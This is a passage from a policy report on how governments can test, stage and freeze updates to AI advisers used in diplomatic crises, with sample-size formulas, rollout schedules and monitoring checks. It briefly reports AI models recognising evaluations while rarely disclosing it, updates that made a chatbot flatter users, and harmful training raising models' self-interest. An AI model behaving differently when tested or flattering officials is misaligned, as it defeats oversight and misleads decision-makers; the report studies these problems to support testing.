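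### Testing with reasoning on and off

Many current models reason before they answer, and Kaplan found that this can hide a change. One of his models was trained on data that was three-quarters harmful. It scored only about 1 point worse on self-interest than a copy trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but 30 points worse when reasoning was off. As little as 256 tokens of reasoning, or a few sentences, hid most of the difference.

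Kaplan doesn't know why. The harmful training contained no reasoning, so it may have changed the model's direct answers more than the answers it gives after reasoning. Reasoning may also let the developer's original safety training take effect. It is unknown whether reasoning hides as much of the harmful training's effect in larger models.

Officials who always use the high reasoning setting still have reason to test with reasoning off, because a vendor can reduce reasoning without changing the model's weights, as OpenAI did in January 2026. If a model's reasoning can't be switched off, the ministry can test at the lowest setting available.

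### How many answers a test needs

Suppose the old version recommends escalation in 20% of answers, and the ministry wants to know if the new version does so in 30%. Two choices determine how many answers it needs. *Significance* of 5% means that if nothing has changed, the test raises a false alarm one time in 20. *Power* of 80% means that if the rise is real, the test detects it four times out of five. The number of independent answers needed from each version is:

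n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old share, p₂ is the new share and p is the average of the two. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.842 from the 80% power. For a rise from 20% to 30%, the formula gives [1.96 × 0.612 + 0.842 × 0.608]² ÷ 0.01, or about 293.

The word "independent" matters. Kaplan wrote each of his self-interest and oversight questions in six different wordings. A model that gives a self-interested answer to one wording is likely to do the same with the next, so six wordings of one question provide less information than six different questions. Repeated runs of one scenario have the same problem. To allow for it, the ministry multiplies n by:

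1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of answers per scenario, and r is the correlation between them, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With five answers per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The ministry then needs about 880 answers from each version, using 176 scenarios. Kaplan's multipliers ranged from about 1 to 3.

| Rise in advice to escalate | Independent answers per version | Answers per version with five runs per scenario | Scenarios |
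|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 35% | 138 | 415 | 83 |
| 20% to 30% | 293 | 880 | 176 |
| 20% to 25% | 1,094 | 3,285 | 657 |

Writing the scenarios is harder than collecting the answers. Xu and Wu gathered 135,000 answers in about two weeks. Extra runs are a poor substitute for more scenarios. With 50 runs per scenario instead of five, the ministry would still need about 150 scenarios to detect a rise from 20% to 30%. Changing the country names in a scenario doesn't create a fully independent one either.

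These figures may be somewhat too high, because the formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. Both versions answer the same scenarios, so comparing them scenario by scenario removes some of the variation. But a government that would rather have false alarms than miss a rise in advice to escalate might want 90% power, which takes about 392 independent answers instead of 293. Detecting a change in rare advice takes far more. Kaplan calculates that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers per version, so an ordinary test could easily miss a doubling in how often a model recommends nuclear weapons.

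Testing several traits also produces more false alarms. With six unrelated traits tested at 5% significance, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. The simplest remedy is to retest any trait that seems to have changed, using fresh questions. When Kaplan did this with self-interest, the fall shrank from about 18 points to 12 but remained clear.

A ministry could save effort if it knew in advance which answers an update would make worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict this for six updates of small open models, using measures such as the new version's confidence and how differently the old and new versions rated the same text. No measure worked best for every task and update.

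Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions. Using it to tell a spoiled answer from an unspoiled one succeeded more than 80% of the time on the main test. But Sheng and Lu had limited that comparison to questions the old version had answered correctly. Without that filter, the figure fell to about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. A ministry asking about a blockade couldn't apply the filter because it wouldn't have the correct answers, so the lower figure would be the relevant one.

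Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old version. This brought a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they describe, because the old version got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. For now, a ministry has to run the full set of tests.

### Accept, restrict or refuse

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a way to use test results to decide whether to adopt an update. The customer sets measurable limits on the model's behaviour in a contract, groups its tests by type of risk, and holds back any update that breaks a limit until somebody has reviewed it.

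In a small trial published in April 2026, Chishti and colleagues ran 25 programming prompts by hand on seven Claude models, three to five times each. Code for logging in and for querying databases was mostly stable, but tasks that required a strict data format often went wrong in new ways. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test and then failed one the next day. The researchers suspect an unannounced change at Anthropic, but with so few runs the failure could have been chance. The trial shows that a customer can write such limits and that grouped tests find faults an overall pass rate would hide. It covered only programming, so it's unclear whether the method would catch a change in advice about war. The researchers also admit that they chose their limits by intuition.

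Limits on how much a model's advice can change after an update should depend on how much harm the change could do. Abbas and colleagues treat a changed answer as a reason to look closer, since the new answer may be better, and they set stricter limits for more serious failures. A ministry might accept a change of 10 percentage points in how often the model recommends one supplier over another, but only 5 points in how often it recommends force.

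A change that is not statistically significant may still be large. Suppose that in the test with 880 answers per version, the old version advises escalation in 20% of its answers and the new version in 21%. The 90% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4.5 percentage points to a rise of about 6.5. Kaplan recommends reporting this range whenever a test finds no significant change. The ministry could accept the update if its limit were 10 points, but with a limit of 5 it would need to test more scenarios first.

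Experts should read a sample of the answers, some chosen at random and some from the scenarios where the two versions differ most. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) recommends that people review at least 10% of the reasoning samples used to validate an AI agent at a bank. In the example, a tenth of the 1,760 answers from both versions would be 176, which a small team can read in a few days. The experts also need the power to stop an update even when the scores look good, because OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 despite its testers' unease.

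Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent as soon as its vendor changes the underlying model, with no exceptions for the two riskiest tiers. That would be a bad rule for a cabinet with no other adviser, which should keep using the old version while the new one is tested. Their plan for later changes in behaviour suits governments better. They would have a person review the agent after a moderate change, and take it out of service after a large or lasting one. They have tried the scheme only in a simulation with artificial data.

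For the tanker adviser, the ministry could accept the new version if every trait stays within its limit. If only the advice on force exceeds its limit, the ministry could use the new version just for drafting and research and keep the old one for recommendations. It should refuse a version that has become much more sycophantic, because flattery could affect every use. It can then add a stronger instruction against sycophancy to the system prompt and repeat the test.

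Refusing an update has little effect if the vendor is about to retire the old version. The ministry therefore needs to test at least one other vendor's model, or one it runs itself, before it has to choose.

### Staged admission

Even a good battery covers only the problems its writers thought of. *Staged admission* means giving an accepted update to low-stakes offices first and to more sensitive ones later. With 60 days' notice, a government might do it like this:

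| Days | Who uses the new version | What staff check |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Testers only | The battery and the expert readings |
| 21–30 | Translators and speechwriters | Complaints, refusals and strange answers |
| 31–45 | Researchers and staff who write routine briefings | A weekly sample, compared with the old version's answers |
| 46–60 | Ministers' advisers, then the crisis team | A repeat of the questions on force and sycophancy |

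The early users can uncover rare faults because they ask so many questions. A fault that spoils one answer in 1,000 has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in 3,000 answers, and a busy translation office could get through that many in a week. But somebody still has to notice the fault, and a slightly bolder recommendation is harder to spot than an odd character in a translation.

Speechwriters using the new version will also learn almost nothing about how it evaluates whether to send a naval escort. Ten days without problems in their office therefore don't justify shortening the tests for the crisis team.

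During a staged rollout, a junior official may draft a briefing with the new version while the minister's adviser checks it with the old one. They could then mistake a difference between versions for a disagreement about policy. To prevent this, the tool should print the version's name on every answer, and officials should keep it when they paste the text into a briefing.

### What can defeat the tests

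A model may recognise a test and behave differently than it would with a real minister. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites British government tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which is now several versions old. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. If a new version recognises tests more often than the old one, that may explain part of any difference in their scores, and the advice officials actually get may have changed by more or less than the test suggests.

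Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. The more test-like self-interest questions showed neither larger nor smaller changes than the others, which is mildly reassuring. But his models had no incentive to hide changes, and he did not study a model that does so on purpose. He suggests using questions drawn unpredictably from real use. A government that keeps a log of real questions already has these, including the typing errors and half-finished thoughts that invented scenarios tend to lack.

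Some changes appear only in long conversations. The large drop in GPT-5's harmful behaviour between August and October 2025 was measured in 20-turn conversations, and a test made up of single questions might have missed it. Germany's digital minister usually has four or five exchanges with a chatbot, so testing only first answers would not cover most of the advice he receives.

Long conversations are hard to compare, because the two versions soon give different answers and the user replies differently to each. *From Preference Data to Personalization* avoids this by giving every model the same fixed context before the test question. A ministry could do the same with an old conversation from its log, then compare the next answer from each version. This would show how each version responds to a minister who has already argued for an hour, but not whether the new version would have led her to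 a different conclusion had she used it from the start. Experts should therefore also hold some full conversations with both versions.

The hardest problem is that even if the tests work perfectly, people can disagree about which version gives better advice. This happens even with questions that have right answers. When Xu and Wu tested how well the models followed instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 when they required the exact format, but only 0.04 points lower when they allowed small differences in format. The larger figure matters to a ministry whose software reads the answers automatically, but a ministry whose staff read them can probably ignore it.

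No scoring rule can show which version gives better advice about the tankers, because paying and sending the escort have the same expected cost. A test can show that the new version recommends the escort more often, but not that it is wrong to do so. Experts who favour a firm response will tend to prefer the new version. Before anyone sees the results, the cabinet should therefore decide how much risk it will accept in the AI's advice. Otherwise, ministers may choose whichever version supports their own views.

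Abbas and colleagues argue that the operator alone should not set the limits, because loose limits make its system look acceptable. Their usual remedy is to publish the limits and the reasons for them. A government can't safely publish how readily its adviser recommends force, since rivals would read it, but it could show the figures to a parliamentary committee in confidence.

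## What to do when an update arrives during a crisis

Testing an update properly takes weeks, but a crisis may leave a government only hours. A *crisis freeze* is a rule that stops all avoidable changes to an AI adviser during a crisis. No government has publicly described using one for an AI model, but officials have long frozen changes to other systems when a fault would do the most harm.

### Freezes that officials already use

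The closest precedent is military. The U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control (C2) for Cyberspace Operations* (2014) describes "periods of non-disruption", in which US Cyber Command halts all maintenance in a region or on particular systems so that commanders can rely on their communications. Cyber Command may do this only for real operations, crises and other events that threaten national security. It also decides whether to grant requests from others for a freeze.

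The California Secretary of State's *California Code of Regulations* also restricts changes to county election software in the 60 days before a statewide election, if they would affect the state's voter registration system. The SEC, which oversees American securities markets, paused some of its own rulemaking while firms were fixing the "millennium bug", a fault that could make old programs read the year 2000 as 1900. Its *Policy Statement on Regulatory Moratorium to Facilitate the Year 2000 Conversion* covered new rules that would force firms to reprogram their computers.

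| Freeze | Who decides | What stops | Exceptions | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military networks | Cyber Command | All maintenance in an area or on named systems | None stated | No date set in advance |
| California voter registration | Set by regulation | Changes that affect the statewide system | Changes needed to conduct the election, with the Secretary of State's written approval | Election day |
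| SEC rules | The SEC | New rules that require major reprogramming | Emergencies and special circumstances | 31 March 2000, ten months after it began |
| AI adviser (proposed, untried) | Head of the crisis team | Changes to the version, system prompt, settings and software | Urgent security fixes, repairs, and a return to a tested version | After 14 days, unless renewed |

California knows its election dates, and the SEC announced its freeze nine months ahead. A crisis comes without such notice, so a government has to write the rules for its AI adviser beforehand and name someone who can start the freeze at any hour.

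### Rules for freezing an AI adviser

The head of the crisis team, or a deputy, should be able to declare the freeze without asking the IT department. The freeze should also bind the leader. Otherwise, a prime minister who dislikes the model's cautious advice could have staff rewrite the system prompt until the model recommends the escort.

The freeze covers everything that shapes the model's answers except the facts it is given. New intelligence still has to reach the model, or its advice will soon be out of date. Governments can't freeze consumer apps, so when they declare a freeze they should also tell ministers to stop asking the chatbots on their phones about the crisis.

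Some changes can't wait, such as closing a security hole that attackers are using to read the cabinet's questions. California's rules usefully define an urgent defect as one that prevents an essential function, endangers safety or security, or permanently destroys data. The vendor then has one business day to analyse or fix the defect and two to supply a solution or workaround where possible, though a cabinet would want these deadlines set in hours.

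An urgent fix still needs some testing. The Washington Administrative Code's *Emergency approval* (2005) lets the state's top election official speed up the testing of an emergency change and waive certification by an outside laboratory, but the approval must state how long it lasts. A government could likewise approve a fix to its AI adviser after an hour of check questions and have the approval expire when the freeze ends, so that it still has to run the full tests. It should also ask the vendor to send the fix alone, because the vendor might otherwise bundle it with new post-training.

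The exemption for returning to a tested version is easy to forget, but without it a freeze could stop a government from rolling back a faulty update.

Postponed changes pile up if a freeze goes on too long, just as they do when a model version stays pinned for a long time. The ECB's *Demystification of ISO 20022 message unfreeze strategy from payments perspective* (2024) describes a plan to move European payment messages from the 2019 standard to at least the 2024 one in a single step, as part of a major release that users would have time to test. A ministry should also test postponed updates before adopting them, and not on the day the crisis ends, when its staff are exhausted.

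### Daily check questions

A freeze stops only the changes a government controls. To detect other changes, staff can ask the AI adviser a small set of *daily check questions* every morning, using the same tool and settings as the ministers' advisers. The set is much smaller than a regression battery because it only has to show that something has changed.

Suppose the set contains 20 questions about the use of force, and staff ask each one ten times. In the past the model has recommended force in 20% of its answers, so they expect about 40 out of 200. The typical random variation is:

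√(200 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 5.7 answers

Staff could set the alarm at three times that distance, so it goes off at 57 or more answers, or at 23 or fewer. A thirteen-day crisis would then have less than a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm, compared with about 1 in 2 at the usual 5% significance level.

| Share of answers recommending force after an update | Chance of an alarm on the first morning | Chance of an alarm by the third morning |
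|---|---|---|
| 35% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 30% | 70% | 97% |
| 25% | 14% | 37% |

The check catches a large shift in advice immediately but will probably miss a small one for days. It can't detect changes in very rare advice, such as recommendations to use nuclear weapons, and even a full battery of tests could miss those changes.

The set should also include some paired questions that reveal sycophancy. If the gap within pairs is normally 10 percentage points, then with ten pairs and ten answers to each version of a question, it would have to reach about 31 points to trigger the alarm.

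Other checks can detect much smaller changes to a model, but they don't show whether or how its advice has changed. Before a model writes a word, it gives each candidate word a probability, and some programming interfaces report the probabilities of the most likely ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first word of the reply. In experiments on small models, this method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a test of 100 algebra questions.

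Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, none of them in OpenAI's 19 services. At that rate, the average service has about a 3% chance of changing during any thirteen days. The chance could be higher for a government's adviser, because the researchers counted only large shifts. It could also be lower, because 34 of the changes affected models with published weights, which many companies host.

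Only 23% of the services on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, reported these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes without them. They look for prompts on which two answers are almost equally likely, so that even a slight change to the model affects which one it gives.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that compares the answers to 800 short requests with an earlier set of answers. The check detected a new model version and new serving software the next time it ran, but it took 18 runs to detect a small cut in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. At one run a day, that is longer than the Cuban missile crisis lasted. During a crisis, a government should run a check like this every few hours.

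Checks this sensitive also go off for harmless reasons. Leshin and colleagues' system flagged a company called Parasail, which had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. When this kind of alarm goes off, a government should run the daily questions at once and stop using the adviser only if the advice has changed too.

### What to do when the advice has changed

Staff should repeat the questions straight away in case the alarm is false. In the meantime, they should act as if it were real:

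1. **Stop using the adviser for judgement.** Officials can still use it for translating and for finding passages in documents, where they can check the result.
2. **Mark the advice given since the last good check.** If the check was normal at 7 a.m. on Tuesday and abnormal at 7 a.m. on Wednesday, every recommendation in between is suspect. After a small shift, which the check may have missed for days, staff should go back further.
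3. **Put the key questions again to the earlier version and to human analysts.** The analysts should write down their answers before they see the model's.
4. **Tell the decision-makers.** They need to know which recommendations are in doubt and what the second look found.

Staff should start with decisions that the government can still reverse. In the tanker case, the second cabinet can recall its warships, while the first can't get its $40 million back.

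A general warning that the AI has become unreliable would be of little use, because ministers might throw out sound advice or ignore the warning. A better note would be specific:

> The AI adviser changed some time after 7 a.m. on Tuesday and now recommends force about twice as often. Two recommendations in your papers date from after the change. The earlier version and two analysts have reviewed both. They agree with the first but advise against the second, which is to send the escort.

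The effects of flattery are harder to undo. Conlon and Schwardmann found that a more sycophantic chatbot left people more confident in their decisions, and a minister may stay confident even after learning that the AI was at fault. The crisis team could ask her to review the evidence again without the AI's advice, although nobody has tested whether that would be enough.

### The April 2025 update in a thirteen-day crisis

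In a hypothetical crisis that begins on Sunday 20 April 2025 and lasts thirteen days, as the Cuban missile crisis did, three allied cabinets each have an AI adviser. The first cabinet uses ChatGPT, and every morning an aide pastes in 20 pairs of questions that test for sycophancy. The second uses the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o through the API. The third runs a Llama model on its own machines.

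Nobody measured how much the April update changed policy advice. Suppose it widened the gap between the answers to the two copies of each question from 10 percentage points to 60. The aide's alarm goes off if the copies differ by at least 12 answers out of 20, and the normal difference is about two.

| Day | What OpenAI did | Office on the consumer app | Office on a pinned snapshot | Office with its own weights |
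|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (Sun–Wed) | No relevant change | Checks normal | Checks normal | Checks normal; hash unchanged |
| 5 (Thu 24 April) | Began the rollout | Check probably normal; some staff may get the new version later, unaware | Check normal | Check normal; hash unchanged |
| 6 (Fri) | Finished the rollout and published a release note | Can read the note, which doesn't mention flattery; check may reach either version | Check normal | Check normal; hash unchanged |
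| 7 (Sat) | Monitored feedback | First check certain to reach the new version; slightly better than even chance of an alarm | Check normal | Check normal; hash unchanged |
| 8 (Sun) | Recognised the problem; changed the system prompt late at night | About a four-in-five chance that the alarm has gone off by now | Check normal | Check normal; hash unchanged |
| 9 (Mon) | Began the rollback | Check may improve, with no clear reason | Check normal | Check normal; hash unchanged |
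| 10 (Tue) | Completed most or all of the rollback and announced it | Learns the cause | Learns of the fault; own check normal | Learns of the fault; hash unchanged |
| 11–12 (Wed–Thu) | Investigated | Checks normal again; staff review the advice from days 5 to 10 | Checks normal | Checks normal; hash unchanged |
| 13 (Fri 2 May) | Published a detailed account | Learns the exact dates of each change | Can confirm that the account concerns ChatGPT | Has no need of the account for its own adviser |

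The aide's questions would probably have led the first office to stop relying on ChatGPT on day 7 or 8. Otherwise, it might have relied on flattering advice until day 10. OpenAI later admitted that it had not proactively announced the update and that its release notes contained too little information. The office couldn't have gone back to the old version in the app, but it could have asked its ally to run the key questions on the snapshot.

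Day 9 would have been the most confusing day. If the new system prompt had reduced the flattery, the aide's check might have looked normal, and the office might have started trusting the adviser again. An unexplained return to normal is also a change, so the office should have waited to trust the adviser until it knew the cause.

As far as the public evidence shows, the second office would have had the same model throughout. But its minister may also have had ChatGPT on her phone. If the app praised her plan while the office's model criticised it, she might have blamed the office. The third office could have been the most certain that its model hadn't changed, because the hash was the same, though that model may have been weaker.

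### A model that disappears overnight

Suppose the same crisis began in June 2026 and all three offices were in Europe, with the first two using Claude Fable 5. The US export-control order reaches Anthropic at 11:21 pm Berlin time on a Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown late that night. By Saturday morning, the offices using the app and the programming interface have lost access to their model, and pinning a version doesn't prevent this, while the third office can still use its own model.

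The shutdown doesn't make earlier advice less reliable, so nobody has to flag it. The danger is that the replacement model may be much more or less ready to recommend escalation. Forrester advised companies to test fallback models before they need them and to list every process that depends on one named model. It also warned that a European or Chinese replacement could come with its own export controls.

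Before relying on the fallback model, staff should test it on the questions in their log that Fable 5 answered earlier in the crisis. If Fable 5 recommended waiting and the fallback recommends force on the same facts, ministers need to know that the change of model caused the difference. Fable 5 came back too late to help in a thirteen-day crisis, and its new filter would have needed testing.

Anthropic also required customer data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. A cabinet could therefore lose access to the model on Friday while the vendor still held the cabinet's questions from the week before. If the vendor's home government were a party to the dispute, the cabinet might well see the withdrawal as a hostile act.

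If California revokes its approval of election software within six months of a statewide election, the revocation takes effect only on the 61st day after the vote. Allies could ask Washington for a similar delay for their crisis teams. Nobody has tried this, and Washington may refuse if it believes a model is dangerous.

### Should vendors hold back updates?

A vendor could protect even leaders who use a phone app by postponing its updates until a crisis ends. This would also keep the advice to both sides of a dispute steady, so neither government's habits would change without warning. No vendor has offered to do this.

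Pausing updates during a crisis would be hard for a vendor to manage. There is nearly always a crisis somewhere, and the vendor would have to decide which ones count. It can't recognise every minister who uses a personal account, so protecting them all would mean pausing updates for the public too. That would delay improvements for everyone, as well as any faults the updates introduce.

A request for a hold would also reveal that a government was worried. The vendor's staff would know at once, the vendor's home government might find out, and a rival that used the same model could notice the postponed release. A government could disguise real requests with drills. If it requested nine holds a year as drills and one for a real crisis, a request alone would indicate only a 10% chance of a crisis, but this would not fool a rival that had also seen warships leaving port.

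Fixed update dates are a better solution. A vendor could update government accounts on four announced days a year, with exceptions for urgent fixes, and let any customer postpone an update without giving a reason. In a government cloud, the department could postpone the update itself. This arrangement is also untried as a crisis measure, but it requires less of vendors than a worldwide hold, and a government could write it into its next contract.

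### Notice between rival states

Rival states have worked together once before to stop a computer fault from looking like an attack. In February 1999, Russia agreed to set up a temporary centre with the United States in case the millennium bug caused a false nuclear alert (Garamone, 1999, *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center*). Under the plan, officers from both countries would sit side by side in Colorado Springs and review satellite data on missile launches (Los Angeles Times, *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*). Eighteen Russian officers took part between 21 December 1999 and 16 January 2000 (*The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*).

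The project nearly failed when Russia left the talks in the spring of 1999 to protest NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo, but Russia later returned. Rivals who want to warn each other about AI updates should therefore agree in peacetime on how to do it, because a crisis may stop the talks just when they become useful.

Governments would find it harder to notify each other about AI updates than to coordinate over the year 2000 date change, when both sides knew the date in advance and could look at the same satellite data. A state that announces a change to its AI adviser reveals that it relies on one, and naming the version makes the state's next move easier to predict. A government could also blame an update for a threat it made deliberately.

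The notice could give only the date on which an adviser changed. For commercial models, the vendor could send the same log entry to every government customer at the same time, so no state would have to admit anything. Each government would then know that the update might have caused a rival's sudden boldness. No state has tried either arrangement for AI advisers, and a vendor's notice would not cover a model that a government had retrained in secret.
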